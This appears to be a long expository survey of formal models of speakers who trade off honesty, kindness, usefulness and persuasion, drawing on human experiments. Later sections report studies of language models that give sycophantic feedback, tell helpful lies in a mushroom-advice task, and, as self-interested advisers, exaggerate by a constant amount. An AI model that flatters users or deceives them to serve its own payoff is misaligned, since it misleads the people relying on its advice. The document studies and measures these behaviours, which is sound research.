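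They added this goal because, in pilot experiments after their 2016 model, people kept choosing indirect answers that informing and kindness could not explain. The 2016 model weighed only those two goals against each other. It explained white lies, and Scontras and colleagues note that it could also infer a speaker's likely goals from what she said and how good the work really was.

### A listener who wonders if she is just being nice

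The speaker with two goals, S1, puts a weight φ on informing and 1 − φ on making the listener feel good. Bob doesn't know Ann's φ, so when she comments on his poem he has to infer two things at once, its quality w and her priorities:

L1(w, φ | u) ∝ S1(u | w, φ) × P(w) × P(φ)

A more sophisticated speaker, S2, chooses her words for this listener. Her utility is

U(u, w) = ω_inf × log L1(w | u) + ω_soc × V(u) + ω_pres × log L1(φ | u) − C(u)

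V(u) is the average rating, in hearts out of three, that Bob thinks his poem deserves after he hears u. The third term, the self-presentational utility, is highest when Bob becomes convinced that Ann has the φ she wants him to see. S1 can't have this goal, because the literal listener she talks to forms no opinion of her motives.

*Social reasoning about social reasoning*, an online chapter on the model, supplies code and fitted word meanings. The figures below use those meanings, with α = 4 and a penalty of 0.35 for any sentence with "wasn't". To simplify the sums, the example limits Bob to three kinds of speaker, all equally likely at first: mostly kind (φ = 0.1), balanced (φ = 0.35) and mostly informative (φ = 0.9). In the published model, he considers the whole range of φ.

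| Ann says | Hearts, to a literal listener | Hearts, to Bob | Mostly kind | Balanced | Mostly informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It was terrible" | 0.4 | 0.1 | under 1% | 21% | 78% |
| "It was amazing" | 2.9 | 2.3 | 55% | 25% | 20% |
| "It wasn't terrible" | 1.9 | 0.7 | 16% | 73% | 11% |

Ann hides very little by saying "It wasn't terrible". Bob thinks it 86% likely that his poem deserves no hearts or one, since someone who liked it would probably have said "good". But Ann does persuade him that she is balanced, and none of her seven other possible answers would do that as well.

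Suppose Ann thinks the poem deserves no hearts and wants Bob to see her as balanced. With weights of 0.35 on informing, 0.10 on kindness and 0.55 on self-presentation, she says "It wasn't terrible" 30% of the time and "It was terrible" 18%. If she drops self-presentation and splits her weight 0.54 to 0.46 between informing and kindness, she says "terrible" 36% of the time, "amazing" 27%, and "wasn't terrible" only 6%. No other split would make "wasn't terrible" her most likely choice in this example. Bob recognises the low opinion behind it, so either "terrible" or "amazing" always serves a mix of the two goals better.

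If Bob were a literal listener, two goals could be enough. A speaker who put 30% of her weight on informing him and 70% on kindness would say "It wasn't terrible" 27% of the time, more often than anything else, because he would take it as mild praise. The case for the third goal therefore depends on a listener alert to politeness.

Ann's best answer also depends on how she wants to look. She should gush if she wants to look kind, be harsh if she wants to look honest, and favour the indirect answers only if she wants to balance the two. Yoon and colleagues note that a speaker who wants to *appear* informative should be more negative than one who simply is informative, and they speculate that a group of such speakers could become steadily more critical.

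### What 202 people would say about a bad poem

The experiment put 202 online participants in the United States in Ann's position. Each read 12 scenarios about someone asking for feedback on a poem, a cake or something similar. The scenarios combined four true states, from zero to three hearts, with three goals: to be informative, to make the listener feel good, or to do both. Participants chose "It was" or "It wasn't" from one menu and "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing" from another. Nobody mentioned self-presentation to them. Yoon and colleagues had preregistered the hypothesis, the models and the method of comparing them.

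As predicted, people used "wasn't" most for bad work when they were trying to be both informative and kind. The difference was large compared with people trying only to be informative, and smaller but still credible compared with people trying only to be kind.

The researchers then fitted versions of the model with different sets of goals. They compared the versions using Bayes factors, which measure how much better one model predicts the data than another and penalize more flexible models.

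| Goals in the model | Variance explained | Log Bayes factor against the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Informing, kindness, self-presentation | 0.97 | – |
| Informing, self-presentation | 0.96 | −11 |
| Informing, kindness | 0.92 | −25 |
| Informing | 0.83 | −275 |
| Kindness, self-presentation | 0.23 | −864 |
| Self-presentation | 0.23 | −874 |
| Kindness | 0.22 | −886 |

The variance figures understate the differences between the models, because people almost never choose some answers, such as "terrible" for a three-heart cake, and most models predict this correctly. The Bayes factors separate the models better. The data were about 70,000 times more likely under the full model than under the runner-up, and tens of billions of times more likely than under the model with only the goals of informing and being kind. The full model was also the only one that predicted a strong preference for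 "not terrible" and "not bad" when the work was bad and the speaker had both goals.

So reweighting the first two goals explains most of what people said, but not the behaviour the model was meant to explain. The runner-up model does not include a goal of being kind, which is a little awkward for a theory of politeness. Most of the apparent kindness in these data could come from speakers wanting to seem kind.

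### Reading the weights

| Instruction | Informing | Kindness | Self-presentation | φ she wants to project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be informative | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Be kind | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Be both | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

Participants who were told to make the listener feel good, and that they need not be informative, still put a quarter of their weight on informing the listener. That seems right for ordinary kindness, since praise that ignored the facts entirely would soon be worthless. More strangely, participants told to be informative put the same weight on informing as those told to be both informative and kind. The two groups differed in how much they cared about kindness and in the image they wanted to project.

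I would be wrong to read 0.31 as 31% of someone's concern, though.

A log probability and a number of hearts are in different units, so the weight on kindness would change if the scale ran to thirty hearts instead of three. The weights also depend on which goals the modeller includes. For the same people under the same instruction to be kind, the weight on informing is 0.25 in the full model, 0.39 when the model leaves out self-presentation, and 0.66 when it leaves out kindness.

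Yoon and colleagues fitted these numbers separately for each instruction. Because the weights add up to 1, there are three free numbers per instruction, as well as α, the penalty for negation and the word meanings, which a separate survey helped to estimate. The experiment therefore shows that one set of equations can reproduce all three patterns of answers with suitable weights. It doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the weights from the instructions, and the researchers say they did not try to model how a social situation produces them.

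### Other reasons to be indirect

In *How to handle the truth*, Carcassi and Franke (2023) return to two goals, being kind and being sufficiently truthful and informative, but the speaker now chooses strategically what content to convey before making the usual choice of how to convey it. Ann might decide to speak as if the poem deserved one heart and then look for words that fit one heart. If this works, indirect speech doesn't require a third goal, but it still requires adding the choice of content to the model, not just changing the weights on the two goals.

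An older explanation is that indirect speakers want to be able to deny what they meant. Lee and Pinker, in *Rationales for Indirect Speech*, give the example of a driver bribing a policeman who may or may not be corrupt. A corrupt officer will accept a veiled bribe, and an honest one can ignore it. Yoon and colleagues reply that deniability protects the speaker to the listener's disadvantage, whereas people are polite even to friends whose interests they share. Yoon and colleagues accept that deniability probably matters more when there is a real conflict of interest.

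Evidence for deniability comes from an asymmetry in how people interpret negation. "Not happy" tends to mean sad, but "not sad" doesn't tend to mean happy. Gotzner and Scontras (2024), in *On the Role of Loopholes in Polite Communication*, reasoned that speakers can more easily deny what they meant when they use subjective words. Across 20 pairs of adjectives, the more subjective a positive word was, the more strongly people took its negation to mean the opposite (a correlation of 0.54). Negative words showed no such relationship.

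Two years later they tested the idea more directly in three experiments, reported in *Speakers Use Indirect Language to Pursue Their Own Goals While Managing Social Relationships* (2026). Each experiment had 60 participants before exclusions and described the speaker differently. The asymmetry appeared for a speaker known to deny what she had implied, but not for one who stood by it. It also appeared for a speaker who protected her own image, but not reliably for one who protected other people's feelings, which is the reverse of what the classic politeness account predicts.

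These results are weaker than they sound. When all three experiments were analyzed together, the estimated asymmetry was 0.31 for the speaker who used loopholes and 0.24 for the polite one, and their ranges of uncertainty overlapped heavily. The experiments also tested the classic account, in which the speaker protects the listener's feelings, but a speaker who protects her own image is close to what Yoon and colleagues had in mind. The listener in their model can even produce the asymmetry. In the example with three kinds of speaker, "wasn't good" and "wasn't bad" literally suggest 0.9 and 2.2 hearts, about equally far from the middle of the scale. Bob takes them to mean 0.4 and 1.1, so he interprets "wasn't good" as bad but doesn't interpret "wasn't bad" as good.

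Berstler suggests that deniability may not depend on doubt. According to MIT News, she connects it to norms against acknowledging what everybody knows. This fits Ann's case rather well, since Bob is already fairly sure that his poem was bad, and the phrase spares them both from saying so. The self-presentational term can't represent such a norm, because it depends only on what Bob believes. According to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, a project called PlauDe aims to model deniability. Its description similarly criticizes current models for leaving out social norms.

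### More than eight answers

Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that real speakers have endless alternatives, such as praising one metaphor or remarking that poems are hard to write. Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, gave the same scenarios to 156 people and three large language models, but let them write their own replies instead of choosing from a menu. Only 42% of the 1,248 replies evaluated the work with an adjective, as the original experiment required. Of those, 6.6% used negation, most often for bad work. Negated evaluations such as "It wasn't terrible" therefore made up about 3% of all replies.

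The model's goals could apply to any set of sentences, so this doesn't refute it. But the eight answers all lie on one scale from terrible to amazing, which forces honesty and kindness into conflict. Someone who can write freely may compliment the imagery and suggest cutting the last verse. Both remarks can be true, and together they are kinder than "terrible" and more useful than "wasn't terrible". Limiting speakers to these answers may have made a third goal look more necessary than it is in conversation.

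### Fitting the model to language models

Researchers have also used the politeness model to measure how language models trade honesty against kindness. Zhao and Hawkins first gave the original multiple-choice task to 11 language models. The correlation with people's choices was 0.75 for GPT-4o, 0.41 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and close to 0.1 for the smallest Llama model. The language models usually chose a single answer where people's answers varied. When the prompt specified no goal, GPT-4o answered almost exactly as it did when told to be informative, while Llama 3.3 70B answered most like a speaker trying to be both informative and kind.

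Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, fitted the full three-goal equations. They used a scale of one to five stars and dropped the penalty for negation, because choosing a longer option from a list takes a language model no extra effort. They estimated word meanings by asking each model whether, say, a speaker who gave a cake two stars thought it was "not bad". They then inferred the weights on the three goals from each model's choices, as Yoon and colleagues had done for people.

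They tested models from 2024 and early 2025 by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Prompts to be informative or kind moved the weights in the expected directions, but further than the same instructions moved people's. By default, models that reasoned before answering projected a more informative image, with φ about 0.2 higher. The difference is hard to attribute to reasoning alone, because the versions with and without it were different models, such as o4-mini and GPT-4o.

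In a second set of tests, Murthy and colleagues tracked two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, through training on preference data, combining each model with each of two datasets and two training algorithms. Most of the change in weights came in the first quarter of training. A dataset designed to reward truthfulness and following instructions led to more weight on informing, and one that emphasised harmlessness led to more on kindness. But the differences between Qwen and Llama persisted with both datasets, so the starting model seemed to matter more than the feedback.

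Murthy and colleagues suggest that sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, can be recognised by a high weight on appearing kind and low weights on being informative and actually being kind. They found this pattern when they told models to make someone feel good rather than give informative feedback.

The data may not support this useful distinction between flattery and kindness. "It was amazing" is both the most pleasing answer and the best way to look kind, so a speaker with either goal will usually give it, and researchers have to infer the weights from the rarer answers. Language models that nearly always pick the same option provide few of those. The fit was also fairly loose. The mean squared error on held-out data was 0.03, which means that a typical predicted proportion was off by about 17 percentage points. Randomly chosen parameters gave an error of 0.06. Murthy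 and colleagues suggest trying the method on models deliberately trained to be sycophantic, where the right answer would be known in advance.

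## Speakers who care what the listener does

Ann cared how Bob would feel about his poem, but speakers often care more about what the listener will do. If a friend is about to step into a busy road and you have time for one remark, you should mention the car rather than a passing cloud. Both remarks might be equally informative, so a speaker with only the informational utility has no reason to prefer the one about the car. In *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021) use this case to motivate a speaker who judges her words by the choices they lead to.

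### A lie that helps

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, give the speaker both aims:

U(u, w) = θ × usefulness(u, w) + (1 − θ) × truth(u, w) − C(u)

The weight on usefulness is θ (the papers write λ). Truth is +1 for a true utterance and −1 for a false one. Usefulness, also called decision-theoretic utility, is the average reward the listener will get from acting on what he has heard:

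usefulness(u, w) = Σ π(a | u) × R(a, w)

The sum is over the actions available to the listener. R(a, w) is the true value to him of action a in state w, and π(a | u) is the probability that he takes that action after hearing u. He estimates each action's value from the speaker's words, then chooses by applying a softmax to those estimates.

In the experiments, a mushroom's tastiness is the sum of a score for its colour (green +2, red 0, blue −2) and a score for its pattern (spotted +1, solid 0, striped −1). A guide knows the scores, but a tourist doesn't and expects 0 from every feature until he hears otherwise. The guide may state one score for one feature.

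Suppose he has to choose between a green solid mushroom worth 2, a green striped one worth 1 and a red spotted one worth 1. Suppose also, to keep the sums simple, that he believes the guide, takes whichever mushroom seems best and breaks ties at random.

| The guide says | True? | He takes | Average tastiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Blue is −2" | yes | any of the three | 1.33 |
| "Spotted is +1" | yes | the red spotted one | 1 |
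| "Green is +2" | yes | either green one | 1.5 |
| "Striped is −1" | yes | the green solid or the red spotted one | 1.5 |
| "Solid is +1" | no | the green solid one | 2 |

No true statement singles out the best mushroom, because its pattern is worth nothing and another mushroom has the same colour, but the false statement does. It gains the listener half a point more than the best true statement, and the guide prefers it once θ is above 0.8. She can tell this lie without the slightly loose word meanings that the persuasive seller needed, because a falsehood here carries only a fixed penalty.

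Most reference games can't separate the two aims, because the listener has to pick out one object, so believing the truth and choosing well are the same thing. When Sumers and colleagues simulated such a game in 2021, a speaker who aimed only to inform and one who aimed only to be useful behaved identically. *The Identity Decision Problem*, part of Linglib, a library of linguistic theories written for a proof checker, describes informational utility as a special case of usefulness in which the listener's task is to name the true state. If he guesses each state with the probability he assigns to it, his chance of naming the true state w after hearing utterance u is L0(w | u). Informational utility is the logarithm of that chance.

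### What people tell a tourist

Sumers and colleagues ran two experiments in which participants acted as guides. In the first, participants could choose any of 30 statements, each pairing one of six features with one of five scores. In the second, they saw a single statement and moved a slider between saying it and staying silent. For many of these statements, the two aims conflicted. "Red is +1" is false but could steer a tourist away from a bad blue mushroom, while the true statement "Spotted is +1" could steer him towards a blue spotted one worth −1.

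Some participants had instructions to favour truth, some to favour usefulness, and some had neither. Linglib's *Signaling Bandits* lists the values of θ that best fitted each group. These values are easier to interpret when converted into the extra tastiness a false statement must gain the tourist to match a true one, which is 2(1 − θ)/θ points.

| Instruction | θ, free choice | Price of a falsehood | θ, say it or stay silent | Price of a falsehood |
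|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favour truth | 0.35 | 3.7 points | 0.15 | 11.3 points |
| None | 0.55 | 1.6 points | 0.75 | 0.7 points |
| Favour usefulness | 0.85 | 0.4 points | 0.90 | 0.2 points |

The best and worst mushrooms differ by only 6 points, so with a penalty of 11.3 for lying, no benefit to the tourist could outweigh it. People without instructions became more willing to say something false as it became more helpful, and neither truthfulness nor helpfulness overrode the other.

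The value of θ isn't a fixed trait, though. With no instruction, it was less than half as high in the second experiment as in the first. It also depends on the scale of the scores, as does the weight on kindness. The experiments are better evidence that people have both aims than of how much weight they give each one.

### Does truthfulness follow from relevance?

Grice gave truthfulness its own maxim, which Wilson and Sperber (2002) argued in *Truthfulness and relevance* was unnecessary. On their account, listeners expect relevance rather than literal truth, so they accept metaphor, exaggeration and loose talk. For example, people often round the time to the nearest five minutes, but Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024) point out in *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?* that they give the exact minute to someone setting a watch. The usefulness term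 explains the difference, because an error of a few minutes changes what the person setting a watch does but usually doesn't matter to other people who ask the time.

If relevance were all that mattered, θ would be 1. Linglib treats the fitted values as falsifying that prediction. I think this conclusion is premature, and the 2021 simulations show why.

 

Sumers and colleagues gave a speaker no truth term and had her advise on every set of three objects out of nine. Only 36% of her statements were true. Her listener earned 1.28 points on average, against 0.54 with a speaker who picked true statements at random. But when he applied what she had told him to other sets of objects, he earned only 0.52. They then had her advise on a choice among all nine objects at once. Now 53% of her statements were true, or 100% if she always picked the most useful one, and they helped the listener much more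 across the sets of three.

So truthfulness can follow from usefulness if the speaker considers a wide enough range of the listener's choices. Even a speaker who always picks the most useful statement may say something false if they consider only one narrow choice. A participant who hesitated to say "Solid is +1" may have valued truth for its own sake, or may have imagined the tourist relying on the tip at the next patch. The fitted θ can't distinguish these motives, but an experimenter could by telling participants that the tourist will never pick another mushroom.

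Being useful can also require more than being sincere. In *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026), Norma, who is careful but fallible, believes that it won't rain, and Bob has a high-stakes decision that depends on the weather. She wouldn't rely on her belief if she were in his position, so she shouldn't simply pass it on. The paper proposes a separate maxim, Consideration, for such cases, but the usefulness term already covers them. If Norma is 95% sure, and Bob would gain 1 by going ahead in dry weather and lose 100 in rain, an unqualified assurance that leads him to go ahead is worth 0.95 − 5 = −4.05 to him on average. The informational utility doesn't depend on how much he could lose.

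### The guide on commission

If the guide instead earns a commission of 2 when the tourist takes the red spotted mushroom, and nothing otherwise, the only change to the equation is that her reward replaces his, R(a, w). Her best statement is then "Spotted is +1" for any θ above zero. It is true, so it also does well on the truth term. The tourist gets a mushroom worth 1. Picking at random would have got him 1.33 on average, and the helpful guide's lie would have got him 2.

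She predicts the tourist's choices the same way the helpful guide does, and only the payoff has changed. *Relevance in Cooperation and Conflict* distinguishes relevance to the speaker's goals from relevance to the hearer's, which differ when the two want different things. Putting more weight on truth can't align them here, because she isn't saying anything false. The tourist would have good reason to discount her advice if he knew about the commission, but he takes it at face value.

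### Deception as regret

If a lie can help and a truth can harm, it is tempting to define deception by its effects. Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Deception in Decision Making*, do this for interactions that may run over several steps. The listener updates his beliefs, using his own assumptions about how the speaker chooses messages, and then takes the action that looks best to him. His regret, summed over the steps, is

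regret = reward from acting on his starting beliefs − reward from acting on his updated beliefs

The speaker counts as deceptive if regret is positive, altruistic if it is negative and neutral if it is zero. (The published equation has the two terms in the opposite order, but the explanation beside it requires this order.) The reward can be the outcome of the listener's task, which gives a task regret, or the accuracy of his beliefs, which gives a belief regret.

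The two can give opposite results. "Spotted is +1" from the guide on commission is deceptive, with a task regret of 0.33, even though it makes the tourist's beliefs more accurate. The helpful guide's "Solid is +1" leaves him with a false belief, but its task regret is −0.67, so it is altruistic.

To see which version matches ordinary judgement, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 50 people to rate how deceptive a speaker was, from 1 to 5, in 1,500 short interactions. These involved a house seller and a buyer, a nutritionist and a patient, or two colleagues making small talk. The table gives each version's correlation with people's ratings.

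| Scenario | Task regret | Belief regret | Both combined | GPT-4's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House sale | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Nutrition | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Small talk | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.19 |

Belief regret matched people's ratings better than task regret in every scenario, so people seem to judge deception more by its effect on beliefs than by its effect on task outcomes. Combining the two measures improved the match, but the weights came from a regression on people's ratings. The combined measure still accounts for only about half the variance in the house sale and 14% in the nutrition case.

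Regret also depends heavily on the assumed listener. In the earlier example, a seller with three good units says "some passed" to keep them for someone else. This raises a literal buyer's belief in the truth from 1/4 to 1/3, which makes her altruistic by belief regret, but it lowers a pragmatic buyer's belief to 1/9, which makes her deceptive. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that a simple model of a naive listener may often be good enough, but a listener who doesn't draw implicatures can't be misled by them.

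A regret score also depends on what the listener is assumed to believe at the start. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* describes a house seller who got a regret score of 2, on a scale that generally runs from 0 to 2.5. The score was misleadingly high because the method started from a poor estimate of the buyer's beliefs. A different measure based on the buyer's beliefs agreed well with human raters.

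Regret also doesn't measure what the speaker intended. In the version of Sartre's story in *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts*, a prisoner protects his comrade by lying that the comrade is in Madrid. He then tells a second lie, which happens to be true and gets the comrade killed. Measured by the interrogators' reward, the second lie makes the prisoner altruistic towards them. The paper's framework avoids this by recording the speaker's honesty, his motive and the outcome separately. Only the first lie is permissible if just the actual outcomes count, but both are if expected outcomes count.

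### Language models as guides

In 2024, Liu and colleagues gave the mushroom task to seven language models, with and without a prompt to reason before answering. Four of them show the range of results when the models could choose any of the 30 statements.

| Model | True | True, with reasoning | Helpful | Helpful, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 100% | 90% | 91% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 98% | 96% | 66% | 73% |
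| Llama 2 70B Chat | 59% | 57% | 74% | 94% |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 91% | 57% | 72% | 83% |

Liu and colleagues concluded that reasoning makes models more helpful but often less honest. Several models clearly became more helpful. The drop in honesty comes mostly from Mixtral Instruct, and the base version of Llama 2 became more truthful with reasoning, going from 41% to 56%.

Some of the apparent lies may also have been mistakes. In one printed example, Mixtral correctly works out that a spotted green mushroom is worth +1 in total, but then states that green is worth +1, when it is worth −1. The false statement does point the tourist to the best mushroom, but the model may have confused the mushroom's score with its colour's. Like the politeness weights that Murthy and colleagues fitted, θ summarises a model's choices without showing how the model made them.

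When choosing between a given statement and silence, GPT-4 Turbo was much stricter than people. With reasoning and no further instruction, its θ was 0.06, compared with 0.75 for people. After it was told that its job was to get tourists tasty mushrooms and that it was allowed to lie, its θ rose to 0.75, so it behaved roughly as people do without those instructions. It shifted to the same value when the task was about houses or restaurant meals.

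*Think Before You Lie* (2026) found the opposite effect of reasoning. It made models more honest in dilemmas where honesty had a downside, and longer reasoning had a larger effect. A model's written reasoning didn't reliably predict its final answer, so good arguments for honesty can't fully explain the effect. The paper hypothesizes that deceptive answers are less stable than honest ones, so generating more text tends to move a model from deception to honesty. This needn't contradict the 2024 result, because the 2026 paper tested newer models and the mushroom task rewards an unusual kind of lie, one that benefits the listener.

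In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani (2026) had eight AI models advise a user about a number that only the models knew. Their payoff was highest if the user's estimate was too high by a set amount. Game theory predicts that an adviser with this bias will give vague ranges. Across 39,569 messages, the models revealed almost everything but exaggerated by a roughly constant amount, which was larger when their bias was larger. Telling them to be honest or to maximize their payoff made hardly any difference.

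A version of the combined utility produces the same pattern. Suppose the true number is w, the adviser wants the user to believe w + b, and the user believes whatever she reports. Her utility falls with the squared distance between her report and each of two targets, w + b with weight θ and w with weight 1 − θ. Her best report is then w + θb, which is too high by the same amount every time, so a user who knew θ and b could subtract θb to recover w. If the truth term were instead +1 for a true report and −1 for a false one, she would either report w exactly or exaggerate by the full b, because a small lie would lower her utility through that term as much as a large one.

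## Persuasive speakers who say only true things

A speaker who says only true things can still choose which ones to mention. In experiments, weak evidence for a claim sometimes makes people less confident in it, which is called the weak evidence effect. Suppose a prosecutor calls only one witness, whose circumstantial evidence points weakly towards guilt. A juror may then become less confident that the defendant is guilty, even though the evidence should make her slightly more confident. One explanation is that the juror expects the prosecutor to present the best evidence available, and so infers that the case is poor.

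The example of the seller with three units can't test this explanation, because her most persuasive true statement is also her most informative one. A test needs pieces of evidence that are equally informative but not equally persuasive.

### The Stick Contest

The game in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* provides such evidence. Two contestants can see five sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, but a judge can't. One contestant earns money if the judge decides that the sticks average more than 5 inches, and the other earns money if the judge decides they average less. Each may show the judge one stick. The judge knows the rules and which outcome each contestant wants.

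A contestant can't invent a stick, and whichever one she shows reveals exactly one of the five. The informational utility is therefore the same for every stick and cancels. For the contestant arguing for "longer", that leaves

P(she shows stick u) ∝ L0(longer | u)^β

With β = 0 she picks a stick at random, and as β grows she becomes more likely to pick her longest one. The table gives the judge's belief in "longer" when she picks at random and when she always picks her longest stick, assuming that every length from 1 to 9 inches is equally likely. His belief starts at 50%.

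| Stick she shows | If she picks at random | If she always shows her longest |
|---|---|---|
| 6 inches | 58% | 4% |
| 7 inches | 66% | 29% |
| 8 inches | 73% | 59% |
| 9 inches | 80% | 80% |

A 6-inch stick is longer than average, so it supports the speaker's claim if she picked it at random. If it is her longest, the other four are all shorter than 6 inches and would have to average more than 4.75 inches for her claim to be true, which is unlikely.

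The researchers recruited 804 people online, of whom 723 passed the checks. Participants first imagined themselves as the contestants, with sticks of 2, 4, 7, 8 and 9 inches, and said which stick each contestant would show first. Then, as the judge, they saw a stick of 6, 7, 8 or 9 inches from the "longer" contestant, or one of 4, 3, 2 or 1 inches from the "shorter" one, and moved a slider between 0 and 100.

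In the first part, 485 people (67%) expected contestants to show their strongest evidence. When they later saw the weakest stick, their average belief in the contestant's claim was 34.7, well below the neutral 50. Among the 238 who had not expected the strongest evidence, the average was 50.1. An earlier sample of 708 people gave a similar result, with an average of 37.5 among those who expected the strongest evidence.

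The effect also appeared when the second contestant replied. People who had seen the first contestant's 7-inch stick became slightly more confident in "longer" after her opponent could only produce a 4-inch one.

### How well does the persuasive model fit?

A judge could react this way without thinking about contestants. In the *minimum acceptable strength* model, he has a threshold in mind, and any evidence weaker than that lowers his belief. The researchers compared this model with a simpler one, in which the threshold is always neutral, and with several versions of their own model. They used WAIC, a score that measures fit with a penalty for flexibility. Lower scores are better.

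| Model | WAIC, with standard error |
|---|---|
| Neutral threshold | 57.7 ± 9.9 |
| Minimum acceptable strength, same for everyone | −13.3 ± 9.6 |
| Pragmatic listener, same for everyone | −13.3 ± 9.5 |
| Mix of literal and pragmatic listeners, fitted to each group | −16.4 ± 9.1 |

The last model has the best score, but its lead of 3.1 is small compared with standard errors of about 9. The standard error of the difference could be much smaller because the scores come from the same participants, but the paper doesn't report it. The comparison is also slightly unfair because only the pragmatic model could treat people differently according to what they had expected contestants to do. With one threshold for everyone, the pragmatic model and its rival tie. A rival with a separate threshold for each group might have done just as well, though it would not explain why the thresholds differed.

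The people who expected the strongest evidence were the ones who counted weak evidence against a contestant, as the pragmatic account predicts. This relationship between the two tasks is better evidence for the social explanation than the scores are.

The best estimate of β was 2.26. A contestant with this β and the five example sticks would show the 9-inch one about 36% of the time, only slightly more often than the 8-inch one, at about 30%. The informing term has cancelled, and α appears in the equation only multiplied by β, so 2.26 is an estimate of the product αβ. It therefore doesn't mean that she cares 2.26 times as much about persuading as about informing.

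The fitted model also lowers every predicted rating by 11 points, to allow for the way people use sliders. Without this adjustment, with β = 2.26 and evenly spread lengths, the equations predict that a pragmatic judge's rating after a 6-inch stick will be about 47%, barely below neutral. The adjustment lowers that to about 36, close to the observed 34.7. It also lowers a literal judge's predicted rating from 58 to 47, fairly close to the other group's 50.1. So reasoning about the contestant explains most of the gap between the groups but less of the fall below 50, much of which comes from the adjustment.

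The study didn't assign people to expect strong or weak evidence, which leaves some doubt about what caused the gap. Inattentive people might have picked an odd stick as contestants and responded less sharply as judges. But the two groups did almost equally well on a stricter test of whether their answers were consistent (89% and 86%). Everyone also played as contestants before judging, which may have prompted them to think about contestants' choices as they judged. Training randomly chosen participants to expect one kind of contestant or the other would give clearer evidence about cause.

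The 238 participants may also not have taken the evidence at face value. Some explained that they would avoid extreme sticks to seem less obvious, or "show some variation to gain trust". This strategy is more sophisticated than showing the longest stick, and someone who expects it has no reason to count a 6-inch stick against a contestant. The researchers sketched a further speaker who is penalized for looking biased. Adding a listener who anticipates this speaker improved the WAIC slightly, to −18.3, but made no difference on a second measure.

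The experiment shows how people respond to a speaker who chooses which true evidence to present. It doesn't test lying, because contestants could only show real sticks. Two speakers with the same β could still differ completely in their willingness to say something false.

### Choosing words that favour a side

Everyone can see that 9 inches is stronger evidence than 6. With words, a persuader has to judge which true sentence makes the best argument. Cummins and Franke (2021), in *Rational Interpretation of Numerical Quantity in Argumentative Contexts*, measure the strength of an utterance u as an argument for a conclusion G by

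log [ P(u is true | G) / P(u is true | not G) ]

By Bayes' rule, a literal listener multiplies his odds on G by the ratio in brackets. This measure therefore ranks sentences in the same order as the β term, which is the log of the probability he then gives G. But the measure has no upper limit, while the β term can't exceed 0.

Suppose a conference will succeed only if more than 120 people come, and any attendance from 0 to 200 is equally likely. An organiser could say "more than 100 people registered" or "more than 110". The first statement is 6 times as likely to be true if the conference will succeed as if it will fail, and the second is 12 times as likely (the paper prints 11, but later uses 12), so "more than 110" looks like the better argument.

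However, hearers tend to read an upper limit into such phrases. "More than 110" suggests that the speaker is counting in tens and would have said "more than 120" if she could. Suppose a hearer is 90% likely to take "more than 110" to mean no more than 120, and equally likely to take "more than 100" to mean no more than 150. After allowing for this, Cummins and Franke get ratios of 2.6 for "more than 100" and only 1.2 for "more than 110", so the vaguer claim becomes the better argument.

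A persuader who predicts a literal listener, as S1 does, would choose the wrong sentence here whatever her value of β. She has to predict a listener who draws implicatures, as Ann did with Bob, so the model needs another level of reasoning as well as another goal.

Cummins and Franke looked for these strategies in real publicity. In 2014 a national assessment graded the research of 154 British institutions, and newspapers turned the grades into several rankings. One used average quality, and another, called "power", multiplied quality by the number of staff. The researchers read announcements from 39 of the top 40 institutions by quality.

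The press officers chose numbers that flattered their institutions. Every institution that described its overall position as "top" something used a round number just above its actual rank. Cardiff, which came sixth for quality, announced that it was among the top five *universities*, which is true if you leave out a specialist cancer institute. Press officers also tended to cite the ranking on which their institution did better. Of the 19 institutions that did better on quality than on power, nine cited quality and none cited power. Of the 19 that did better on power, 11 put power first, and eight of those never mentioned quality.

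The press officers were much worse at avoiding feeble claims. Several announced that their university had "world-leading" research, which 151 of the 154 institutions could truthfully have said. A claim should raise a sceptical reader's opinion of a university only if it is stronger than anything a mediocre university could probably have truthfully said. Game theorists have shown that scepticism can, under some conditions, force speakers to disclose everything, but these press officers evidently didn't expect their readers to be very sceptical. Perhaps they assumed that readers wouldn't know what the other universities could say, in which case the claim was a better argument than it looks. The strength of an argument depends on what the listener knows about the alternatives, and RSA normally treats that knowledge as common ground.

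Experiments let researchers control the facts that speakers describe. Linglib's *Strategic Use of English Quantifiers* describes one in which 60 people saw tables of exam results for five students and twelve questions. They completed the sentence "In this exam … of the students got … of the questions …" with "all", "most", "some" or "none" in the first two gaps and "right" or "wrong" in the last. They were told to make the results sound good or bad. Macuch Silva, Lorson and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic use of English quantifiers in the reporting of quantitative information*, report that people clearly favoured some combinations. In a second experiment, people who had to make very bad results sound good tended to use weaker quantifiers than they could have. A weak description such as "Some of the students got some of the questions right" is true of almost any exam. People also tended towards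 positive descriptions even when told to be negative, so they probably had other goals besides the one in the instructions.

In *Modeling manipulative language use*, Macuch Silva, Cummins and Franke built an RSA speaker for choices like these, with a single weight that ranges from purely informative to purely argumentative. They fitted the model to a production experiment, and the results suggested that people care about argument as well as information. But some people's choices were more manipulative than any trade-off between the two goals predicted. The researchers call these results initial. If they hold up, adjusting one weight isn't enough to describe persuaders, even those who say only true things.

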